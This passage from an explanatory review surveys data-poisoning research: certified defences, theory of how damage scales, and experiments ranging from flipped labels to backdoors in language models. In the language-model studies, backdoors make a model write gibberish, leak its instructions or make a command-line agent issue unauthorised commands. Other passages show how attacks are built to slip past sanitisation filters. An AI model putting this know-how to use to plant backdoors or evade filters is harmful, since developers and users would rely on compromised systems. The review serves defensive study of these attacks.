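This trade-off may be hard to avoid. If a model needs about *s* samples to be reasonably accurate, a training set of *N* samples is enough for about *N*/*s* models, and the certificate can't exceed half that number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true and the developer uses the most data-efficient learning method, voting over parts comes within a constant factor of that limit. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and a constant factor could make a large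 practical difference.

### Certificates from 2026

Several recent certificates do better, mostly by assuming a weaker attacker or using more information about the models. In the vote above, the developer assumes that one bad sample is enough to turn a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for attackers who can only flip labels. They compute how many flips it takes to turn each model, then find the fewest flips needed to overturn the vote. With only ten models on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified images withstood 219 flipped labels, while the ordinary certificate could never have gone above five. Splitting the same data among 1,000 models of the same kind lowered the figure from 219 to 173.

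The newer method needs far fewer models, but it doesn't certify the most label flips. Levine and Feizi had already certified 392 on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 models that shared features learned from the unlabelled photographs. The newer certificate is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks only approximate. Neither certificate protects against someone who can insert new samples, so both are much more useful against the labelling contractor of the previous section than against the member of the public.

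When labels are scarce, the developer may not be able to split them. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one common dataset with seven classes, a split into 281 parts left each model with an average of four labelled nodes. Even a split into 80 parts reduced accuracy to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. They had each model label the nodes it was most confident about and train on those too. This improves the guarantees considerably, but the ceiling of half the number of models remains.

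*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training samples and the test input. The developer trains many models, each on a small random sample of the data with random noise added, then adds noise to the test input and averages the models' predictions. On the 1s and 7s, with 2% of the training data poisoned, the system was correct and certified on over 45% of test images. An earlier method could certify none once more than 0.5% was poisoned. Two per cent is about 260 images, close to the 250 in the earlier example. But the attacker can only replace existing images, not add new ones, and each replacement can differ only slightly from the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the allowed change is about as large as turning one black pixel white. Rose and Oprea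 trained 10,000 models for the digit experiments and 1,000 for the photographs.

Ghitu and Wicker's work is the closest to the systems that developers are building now. They took 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among 150 software tools, divided them into 500 parts of 100 examples, and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter language model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. Fine-tuning all 500 models took under two hours on one GPU. Running them one after another increased the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds, though a developer with enough hardware to run them all in parallel could get it back to 0.3 seconds. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

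Free text is much harder to certify than a choice of tool, because a change to one token affects all the tokens after it. In another experiment, 20 models were trained on human preference data. With one example changed, the best method could guarantee about the first eight tokens of a reply on average. With nine changed, it could guarantee only about one. It is easier to guarantee that the system won't produce one particular harmful reply. All 20 or 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so if someone has poisoned that model, every copy inherits the problem and the certificate gives no protection against it.

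Certificates are also pessimistic, so a defence with a weak one may still be useful. Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can certify against. In the single model's most vulnerable case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against that model and 5.7% of the time against the vote. But they tested only one attack here, and an attacker who knew about the vote might do better. All four of these certificates still require hundreds of models to cover 250 arbitrary insertions.

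### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

Another line of theory asks how quickly things get worse as the share of poison rises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models of several sizes on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean baseline. They measured the relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on clean text that neither model had seen. If *ε* is the poisoning rate, the increase was roughly

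Δ ≈ *C* × *ε^a*,

which is a power law. The constant *C* and the exponent *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, and *a* was generally not a whole number.

This is odd, because the simplest theory predicts *a* = 2. In the courier company example, if a share *ε* of the records are fake entries of 120 minutes, the average moves by 100*ε* minutes, and the extra squared error on honest parcels is (100*ε*)². This error is 25 with 5% poison and 100 with 10%, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage.

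Halder and colleagues prove that the same thing happens much more generally. If the loss is smooth (strictly, analytic) and the clean model sits at a nondegenerate optimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction like the bottom of a bowl, then a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. The loss is flat at the optimum itself, so it rises with the square of that small movement, and therefore with *ε*². Except in special cases where the squared term vanishes, any other exponent means that one of the assumptions has failed.

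Poisoning can cause larger errors when data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not very rare. Suppose a company estimates its average delivery time from records of which a fraction *ε* are fake, and the chance that an honest parcel takes longer than *t* falls off like *t*^(−*q*). The company caps all records at some value *τ* to limit the influence of the fakes. A low cap removes real information, which causes an error of about *τ*^(−(*q*−1)), while a high cap lets each fake record shift the average more, which causes an error of about *ετ*. The best compromise sets *τ* at about *ε*^(−1/*q*), and the squared error then grows as *ε*^(2−2/*q*). For *q* = 2, the squared error grows as *ε*, compared with *ε*² when the data are bounded.

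The full model has many parameters, and this result holds when there is ample data for each one. When data is scarce, a single poisoned sample can dominate the parameter it affects, and the exponent becomes *q*/(*q* + 2), or 0.5 for *q* = 2. The difference is large at low poisoning rates. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 with exponent 2, by 100 with exponent 1, and by only 10 with exponent 0.5. Simulations of the model agreed with both formulas.

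Halder and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the language models' behavior. They suggest that stopping training after a finite time works like the cap, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which the loss curves only weakly. This gives a fractional exponent only if these weak curvatures follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Their numerical evidence comes from one model with about 168 million parameters, and parts of the calculation were unreliable. They must also assume that training lasted about as long as the theory requires, and they have not carefully tested very small poisoning rates.

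The power law describes general quality, not backdoors. The experiments behind it used more poison than backdoor studies do, by design, and did not measure attack success rates. A backdoor can work while perplexity on clean text hardly changes, so a developer can't use this law to estimate how many documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

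## Controlled experiments on small models

Retraining a small model takes seconds or minutes, so an experimenter can repeat a run with dozens of seeds, or try ten poisoning rates where a language-model team might have time for only one. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned models that predict house prices. Their slower attack took under seven minutes to compute, and their proposed defence ran in 0.02 seconds. These short run times also let them test four older defences against the same poison.

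It is harder to say what such cheap experiments tell a developer whose model is thousands of times larger.

### Flipped labels and stamped triggers

In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two of the simplest attacks. They drew 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which both contain small greyscale images in ten classes. They trained logistic regression, linear support vector machine (SVM) and random forest classifiers. The first two add up weighted pixel values, while the random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

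For label flipping, the researchers randomly selected 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and gave each a random wrong label without changing the image itself. For trigger stamping, they added a white three-by-three-pixel square to the bottom right corner of randomly chosen images and relabelled those images as class 0. They retrained every classifier under every condition, producing 42 models including the clean baselines. They then tested each model on the unmodified test images. They also tested the backdoored models on the roughly 1,800 test images from classes other than 0, with the square added.

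| Data and model | Clean baseline | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 5% stamped | Attack success, 5% stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 87.65% | 85.90% | 83.00% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 81.25% | 80.45% | 79.05% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 94.20% | 94.40% | 94.00% | 94.80% | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 81.05% | 79.75% | 77.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
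| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 71.50% | 70.05% | 70.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 83.85% | 83.95% | 84.35% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

All columns but the last show accuracy on ordinary test images. Flipped labels lowered the linear models' accuracy by up to seven percentage points, which a developer would probably notice. With the stamped trigger, 16 of the 18 backdoored models lost less than one point of accuracy, and the attack succeeded on at least 96.67% of stamped images in every case. The random forest was the most accurate model on clean data and also learned the trigger perfectly in most conditions, so high accuracy does not show that a model is secure.

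All of these results come from a single random seed, which fixed both the sample of images and the choice of which ones to poison. Some of the effects are still large enough to trust. As the share of wrong labels rose, logistic regression on the digits classified 48, 83 and then 141 fewer of the 2,000 test images correctly, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a series. The random forest on the clothing pictures classified 14, 12 and 4 fewer correctly. Quadrupling the number of wrong labels is very unlikely to have helped it, so the differences among those three figures are presumably noise. The forest clearly withstood random flipping better than the linear models did, but these runs can't show whether 20% wrong labels harmed it more than 5%. Ten seeds would have settled most of this, but would have required training 420 small models instead of 42. Khan and Abusaqer also warn against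 reading the result as evidence of general robustness.

The trigger was easy to learn because each MNIST digit sits inside a black margin, so the corner pixels never vary in clean data. When 5% of the training images had a white corner and were all labelled 0, a white corner always meant the label 0. Both linear models also rescaled each pixel by its spread over the training set. A pixel that is white in 5% of images and black in the rest is about 4.4 standard deviations above its average when white, which gives a linear model a very strong signal. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time even at the lowest rate tested, so the experiment did not show at what rate it starts to fail, which is what a defender would most need to know.

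### Poisoned doses of a blood thinner

Label flipping has a counterpart in regression, where a model predicts a number. Jagielski and colleagues poisoned linear models of interest rates, house prices and doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20% in four-point steps and averaged the results over five runs. One attack used only summary statistics of the data and took a fraction of a second. The other solved the two-level problem approximately, choosing both the features and the false value of each poisoned record, and raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7.

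They then translated the errors into doses. With 20% poison, one common type of linear model changed its predicted dose by at least 139% for half the patients and at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poison, the change was about 75% for half the patients.

Few attackers could supply a fifth of a medical dataset. A follow-up paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020), tested a more realistic amount. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied about 1.7% each on average, so Müller and colleagues added 2% poisoned data. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the training data and had only a smaller dataset of the same kind. The median error over seven types of model rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20% of the correct one dropped by 21%. One dishonest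 contributor could therefore do serious damage, though less than the 2018 figures showed.

The follow-up also showed that the success of the 2018 statistical attack depends on the type of model. The attack places its records at the extremes of every feature, where real patients are rare. A linear model tilts towards these records, which also shifts its predictions for everyone else. A neural network or another nonlinear model can fit both the attack's records and the real ones, so the attack fails. Müller and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the features of realistic records and moving only the dose to the opposite extreme, which directly contradicts the real data.

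Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM against their own attacks. It fits the model to a random part of the data, keeps the records that this model predicts best, refits on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. In their tests it brought the error back to within 1% of the clean model's. But the user has to set how many records TRIM discards, and those tests used the true number. A developer wouldn't know the share of poison, which may be zero. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from zero to 10%. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded useful records. Their own version, iTrim, searches for the right share, and it did consistently better on 26 datasets.

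### When the attacker knows the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested existing attacks against five automatic filters that discard unusual training samples. The filters stopped every attack, so a developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that the filters work.

They then designed attacks around the filters. With the filters in place, they used 3% poison to raise the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. One filter discards samples that lie far from their five nearest neighbours. An attacker can defeat it by placing the poison in a tight cluster, so that each poisoned sample has others close by. Another filter measures each sample's distance from the average of its class, and a few per cent of poison hardly moves that average. To get past this filter,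 the attacker searches only among samples that would pass.

Koh and colleagues also found a way to evade filters based on training loss. These filters seem harder to fool because poison contradicts the clean data, so the model should fit it badly. The researchers first looked for "decoy" parameters, which fit the training data fairly well but make many mistakes on test data. They then looked for poison that leads the training procedure to those parameters. A model that has learned this poison fits it well, so the poison has low loss and passes the filter.

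The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the training procedure and even the test set, and attacked only linear classifiers. An outsider would probably do worse. Some of the poisoned data might also have looked odd to a human reader. Still, the same filters gave opposite results in the two rounds of tests, and only the design of the attack had changed. Stopping fixed attacks, however many, therefore does not show that a defence would stop an attacker who adapts to it. To test that, the experimenter has to give the attacker the filter's rule and threshold, rerun the optimisation with the same budget and the filter as a constraint, and report the worst result.

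By this standard the evidence for TRIM is incomplete. Jagielski and colleagues tested it against poison that they had optimised for models without TRIM. They also proved a bound on the error, but it applies to the best possible choice of records, and TRIM may settle on a worse one. TRIM selects records by how well the model fits them, a property that the decoy method exploits. Koh and colleagues did not attack TRIM, so this is only a reason for suspicion.

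Huber regression, an older method that limits the influence of records with large errors, can perform very differently depending on the attack. On the warfarin data, the attack by Müller and colleagues raised its error only from 8.40 to 8.46, a smaller increase than for any of the other six models. But when Jagielski and colleagues poisoned house-price data with records that resembled real ones, Huber regression had more than three times the error of a model with no defence. The comparison is loose because the datasets and doses differ. Still, a developer who had seen only the warfarin result would have judged Huber regression a strong defence, and the poison that defeated it on house prices was not designed to do so.

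### Generative and self-supervised image models

An attacker who targets an image generator can aim for something subtler than wrong labels. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) changed how often two features appear together in the output without changing how often each one appears.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 portraits. Half of the people smile and half wear glasses, independently of each other, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 portraits. The attacker edits glasses onto 500 smiling people who had none, and removes them from 500 unsmiling people. The set still has 5,000 smiles and 5,000 pairs of glasses, but now 60% of the people with glasses smile. The correlation between the features has gone from zero to 0.2. In symbols, if the attacker adds *ε* to the share of portraits with both features, and *u* and *v* are the shares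 that lack each one, the correlation becomes

*ε* / √(*u*(1 − *u*)*v*(1 − *v*)),

which is 0.05/0.25 in the example.

Mohus and colleagues trained two recent types of image generator on celebrity photographs and on recipes with pictures. They report that the associations between features in the generated images shifted considerably, while the frequency of each feature and a standard score of image quality stayed about the same. Someone inspecting the images one by one would see nothing wrong, but a medical classifier trained on such synthetic images could learn a connection that doesn't exist.

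However, the attacker in the example had to edit 1,000 of 10,000 images to create a fairly weak correlation. Mohus and colleagues have in mind a supplier who prepares the whole dataset and so could make these edits, but a member of the public could not. They also argue that checking every pair of features is infeasible in practice. This seems too pessimistic for labelled features, since 40 features make only 780 pairs. Their stronger point is that the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled.

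Self-supervised models learn from images without human labels, and developers use them to pick training images from huge web collections. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a detector that screens images chosen this way for poisoning. The pretrained model ImageBind turns each image into a list of numbers, which a conventional classifier uses to label the image as clean or poisoned. Gupta and Passerone built 20 versions, using four types of classifier and five amounts of training data, and evaluated them on 176,200 images and three attacks. The versions with a support vector machine did best, including on two collections of faces from outside the training distribution.

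To cover a new attack, a developer would add another detector to the ensemble. That is reasonable for known attacks, but developers can't train a detector for an attack nobody has seen. Since ImageBind is publicly available, an adaptive attacker could also run candidate images through it and keep those whose embeddings look ordinary.

### From small models to larger ones

Cinà notes that it is often unclear why poisoning attacks work so well in the settings they were designed for. The best evidence on this question comes from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which reran four published attacks on image classifiers and then changed the set-up one piece at a time.

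All four attacks are clean-label attacks that make small changes to training images. In feature collision, the altered images lie very close to one chosen target image in the network's internal representation, so the network gives the target the same label as the altered images. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several altered images in that representation. The other two attacks create backdoors triggered by a small patch. The clean-label backdoor puts the patch on the training images, while in the hidden-trigger backdoor the patch appears only at test time.

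Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition with randomly drawn targets, which keeps the standard error to five percentage points or less. Three of the original papers used between 10 and 50 trials. In the table, a dash means the original set-up already met the condition.

| Attack | Original set-up | Normalisation, augmentation and usual optimiser | ResNet-18 as victim | Pretraining on separate data | Architecture unknown to attacker |
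|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | – | 100% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 2% | – |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 25% | 2% |

(For the convex polytope attack in the third column, the main text gives 19% and the appendix 12%.)

Changing only the architecture reduced feature collision's success rate from 92% of trials on a variant of AlexNet, an old design, to 4% on ResNet-18, a more widely used one. All four reruns omitted data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Adding it and normalising pixel values reduced the clean-label backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. The backdoor's trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the lower right corner, which cropping can remove and flipping moves to the other side. Khan and Abusaqer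 used a patch of the same size in the same corner and also trained without augmentation. Their success rates might hold up better with augmentation because their attacker could also change labels, which helps a great deal, but they didn't test this.

Training from scratch was harder still for the attacker. In a common test with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, all four attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials. But the gradient-alignment attack from *Witches' Brew*, designed for training from scratch, averaged 26% in the same test, with 45% on the architecture available to the attacker and 8% on VGG11, the least similar architecture. Preparing the poison on several architectures at once also helped. With 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, feature collision succeeded against unknown architectures in 17% of trials when the attacker used one network and in 69% when the attacker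 used several. The rule about adaptive attackers therefore also applies to ordinary training choices, so a developer can't count augmentation or an unusual architecture as a defence just because attacks that ignored it failed.

A backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged in very different models, from random forests to the language models of Hu and colleagues. The success rates and ranking of attacks generalize much less well across models.

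The poisoning rates in these experiments generalize least well to other settings. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, an attacker who controlled a tenth of one class would control 0.01% of the data. The lowest rate in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment was 500 times higher.

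Khan and Abusaqer kept the training set at 8,000 images, so their results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned images mattered. Schwarzschild and colleagues separated the two by holding the share at 1% and enlarging the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%, as expected if success depends on the number of poisoned images. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, even though the attacker had a hundred times as many poisoned images.

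## Controlled experiments on language models

Repeating a language-model experiment from pretraining onwards takes a lot of computing. Hu and colleagues needed 16 high-end graphics processors for four and a half days to pretrain each of their four-billion-parameter models, which are small by commercial standards. Experimenters can therefore vary only a few things. So far, the most important choice has been whether to fix the poisoned share of the corpus or the number of poisoned documents.

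### Poisoning a fixed share of the corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and then through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two replies. The simulated attacker had no influence on these steps and did not know how conversations would be formatted for the finished assistant.

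Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models:

- after a trigger, the model writes gibberish;
- after a trigger, it repeats the text it has been given, which may include private instructions;
- after a trigger, it complies with harmful requests;
- with no trigger at all, it favours one product over another or gets a factual comparison wrong.

An attack counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both steps, compared with clean models. Three of the four attacks met this fairly weak criterion, and the gibberish attack far exceeded it. Output counted as gibberish if a second language model assigned its average token a probability below 1%. The poisoned assistants wrote gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, but were indistinguishable from clean models by this measure when the trigger was absent.

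Zhang and colleagues used a different comparison for the text-repeating attack, because a user can often get a clean model to reveal its instructions by asking cleverly. They compared the backdoor with a hand-written request to clean models, taking the best of ten attempts in both cases. The backdoor revealed more than the request did in models with over a billion parameters, and slightly less in the smallest.

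The experiment on false beliefs used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each tested with phrasings that were not in the poisoned data. Poisoned models leaned consistently towards the attacker's answer. But the test only compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers. A model could assign a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one and still usually write something else.

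Only the attack on harmful requests failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. This seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove their backdoors. However, they had planted those backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which may have a more lasting effect than poisoning a thousandth of a pretraining corpus. The models of Zhang and colleagues may also have been too weak for the attack. The trigger still affected them, often making them produce incoherent text, and a more capable model might have given a usable harmful answer.

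Zhang and colleagues then tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted through post-training at 0.001%, the second-lowest rate they tried.

This design can't show whether the share or the amount of poison matters, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a 0.001% share was always a million poisoned tokens. The fixed corpus also meant that the largest model trained on about 14 tokens per parameter and the smallest on about 166, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data.

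### Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack, using more training data for larger models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computation. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data.

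To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

As a share of training tokens, 250 documents came to 0.0035% for the 600-million model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion one.

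The two studies agree fairly well on the number of poisoned tokens an attack needs. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect from 100,000 tokens and a strong one from a million. Souly and colleagues found that attacks failed with about 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and succeeded with 420,000 (250 documents). The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested theirs straight after pretraining.

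"Near-constant" is also a fairly loose description. The experiment tested only three doses, so the number of poisoned documents needed could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ between models. The results would have been the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest 240. They rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the training data, which would have multiplied the number by more than 20, but they don't rule out one that doubles between the smallest model and the largest.

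### Resuming the training of an existing model

Pretraining dozens more models to test other factors would have cost too much, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers have published snapshots from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and added poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

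The models in these experiments trained on batches of 1,024 examples, and each batch produced one update to the parameters. The experimenters varied the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. Overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, whatever the rate.

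The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the behaviour when poison filled a larger part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. If 512 poisoned examples fill half of a single batch, they affect only one update, whereas they affect 512 updates if they are scattered over 512 batches. Poison that an attacker posts on the web would normally end up scattered anyway.

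They also poisoned snapshots from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end. With the same learning rate (the size of each update), all three learned the backdoor after four batches of pure poison, although the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first. The amount of clean data therefore made little difference in either experiment, but the four batches contained 4,096 poisoned examples, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough in the main experiment.

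### How well backdoors survive clean training

When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoors slowly faded. In one test the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so each further step had less effect. Going from 100 to 200 steps would lower the rate about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first also faded at different speeds, depending on how the experimenters had mixed the poisoned data into the training batches. One backdoor initially weakened faster than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength immediately after planting is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last.

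The same clean training made one of the backdoors more precise. Right after poisoning, the model with this backdoor sometimes switched languages in response to a similar but incorrect trigger. It soon stopped doing so but still responded to the real trigger. A developer who tests for backdoors using inputs that resemble the trigger would therefore find it harder to detect poisoned data introduced early in training.

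Post-training weakened the backdoor much more than further pretraining did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. However, the experimenters knew that the planted behaviour was a switch to German and chose examples to correct it. A real developer has some idea of what to correct when the attacker's goal is compliance with harmful requests, because safety training already covers that, but would have no reason to include the right examples for an unexpected behaviour.

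Souly and colleagues say that they did not assess realistic post-training, and their simulated post-training mostly removed the backdoor. Their study therefore doesn't show that poisoned behaviour survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO, although Hu and colleagues cite it as showing this. The evidence for survival has to come from Zhang and colleagues and from the agent experiments described below.

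### Poison in the fine-tuning data

A labelling contractor could have direct access to the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open eight-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each poisoned example contained a harmful request followed by a trigger, and a response that complied. For each one, they added an example of the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger, which helps the model learn to comply only when the trigger is present. The rest of the data was harmless.

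Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. If the dataset has *n* examples and *β* of them are poisoned, then

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

As *β* grows, 0.86^*β* shrinks towards zero, so the power of *n* approaches 1 and the success rate approaches 86%. Dataset size has little influence because its exponent is already close to zero. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000.

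Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, and another of their results supports this. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, their fitted formula predicts that 80% success requires 32 to 37 poisoned examples over the same range of dataset sizes, whereas the experiments required 50 to 90. The weak dependence on *n* is probably real, but these formulas aren't accurate enough to set a safety limit.

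Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering a learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When fine-tuning began with the poisoned examples, the clean examples that followed could weaken the backdoor, and 100,000 of them almost eliminated it. Poisoned examples at the very end worked if there were at least 100, but much less well when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last updates were then tiny.

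These experiments also show why the clean baseline has to go through the same fine-tuning as the poisoned model. The original Llama model answered 95% of 100 easy science questions correctly. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, it answered 75% correctly, while a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples answered 50%. The fine-tuning itself, not the poison, caused the loss, partly because the data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models no longer answered reliably with a letter.

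### An agent that issues an unauthorised command

Gibberish is easy to notice and of limited use to most attackers. Hu and colleagues tested a more serious attack, in which a command-line agent issues an unauthorised command when it meets a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

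They compared ordinary text as a trigger, which the victim's own requests could contain, with a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The table gives their results at the end of post-training, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Parameters | Trigger | Command in any of 32 tries | Command in a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
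| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

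The third column counts prompts for which at least one of 32 tries produced the command. The last column counts individual tries, so it gives the relevant rate if an agent encounters the trigger only once.

The share of prompts that ever led to the command can't be calculated from the rate per try alone, because some prompts were much riskier than others. In the most successful run with the rare string, the largest model issued the command in about 4% of single tries. If every try on every prompt had carried that chance, about 73% of the prompts would have led to the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. The model issued the command in about one in five tries on those prompts and never on the rest. A developer testing for such a backdoor should therefore test many different prompts rather than try a few prompts many times.

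Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, although all sizes were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. For ordinary text, even the weakest four-billion-parameter run did better than the strongest 1.7-billion-parameter run. The smaller models varied so much between seeds that a single run of each could have been misleading.

The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the prompts also differed. The rare string appeared in or beside routine tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed any task that involved downloading or installing something. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up software, where the unauthorised command is a much less surprising reply. This difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

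The clean models' results show that the poison caused the models to issue the command. Showing that the trigger was also responsible requires giving the poisoned models the same prompts with something neutral in place of the trigger. Hu and colleagues report such a test for the rare string but not for the setup requests. Their poisoned models never issued the command on 300 ordinary command-line tasks, but those tasks were not matched to the setup requests, so the models may have learned to respond partly to setup requests in general.

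The backdoor hardly weakened during post-training. With ordinary text, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates at the same stages were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

The form of the poison made a large difference. Following Zhang and colleagues, some poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant issues the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how a system works. All the figures above come from the prose version. With imitated conversations, the largest model reached only 3.2% for ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training doesn't correct, while imitated conversations teach a pattern that clean conversations easily overwrite. They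 didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, a filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts in web text would miss the more dangerous poison.

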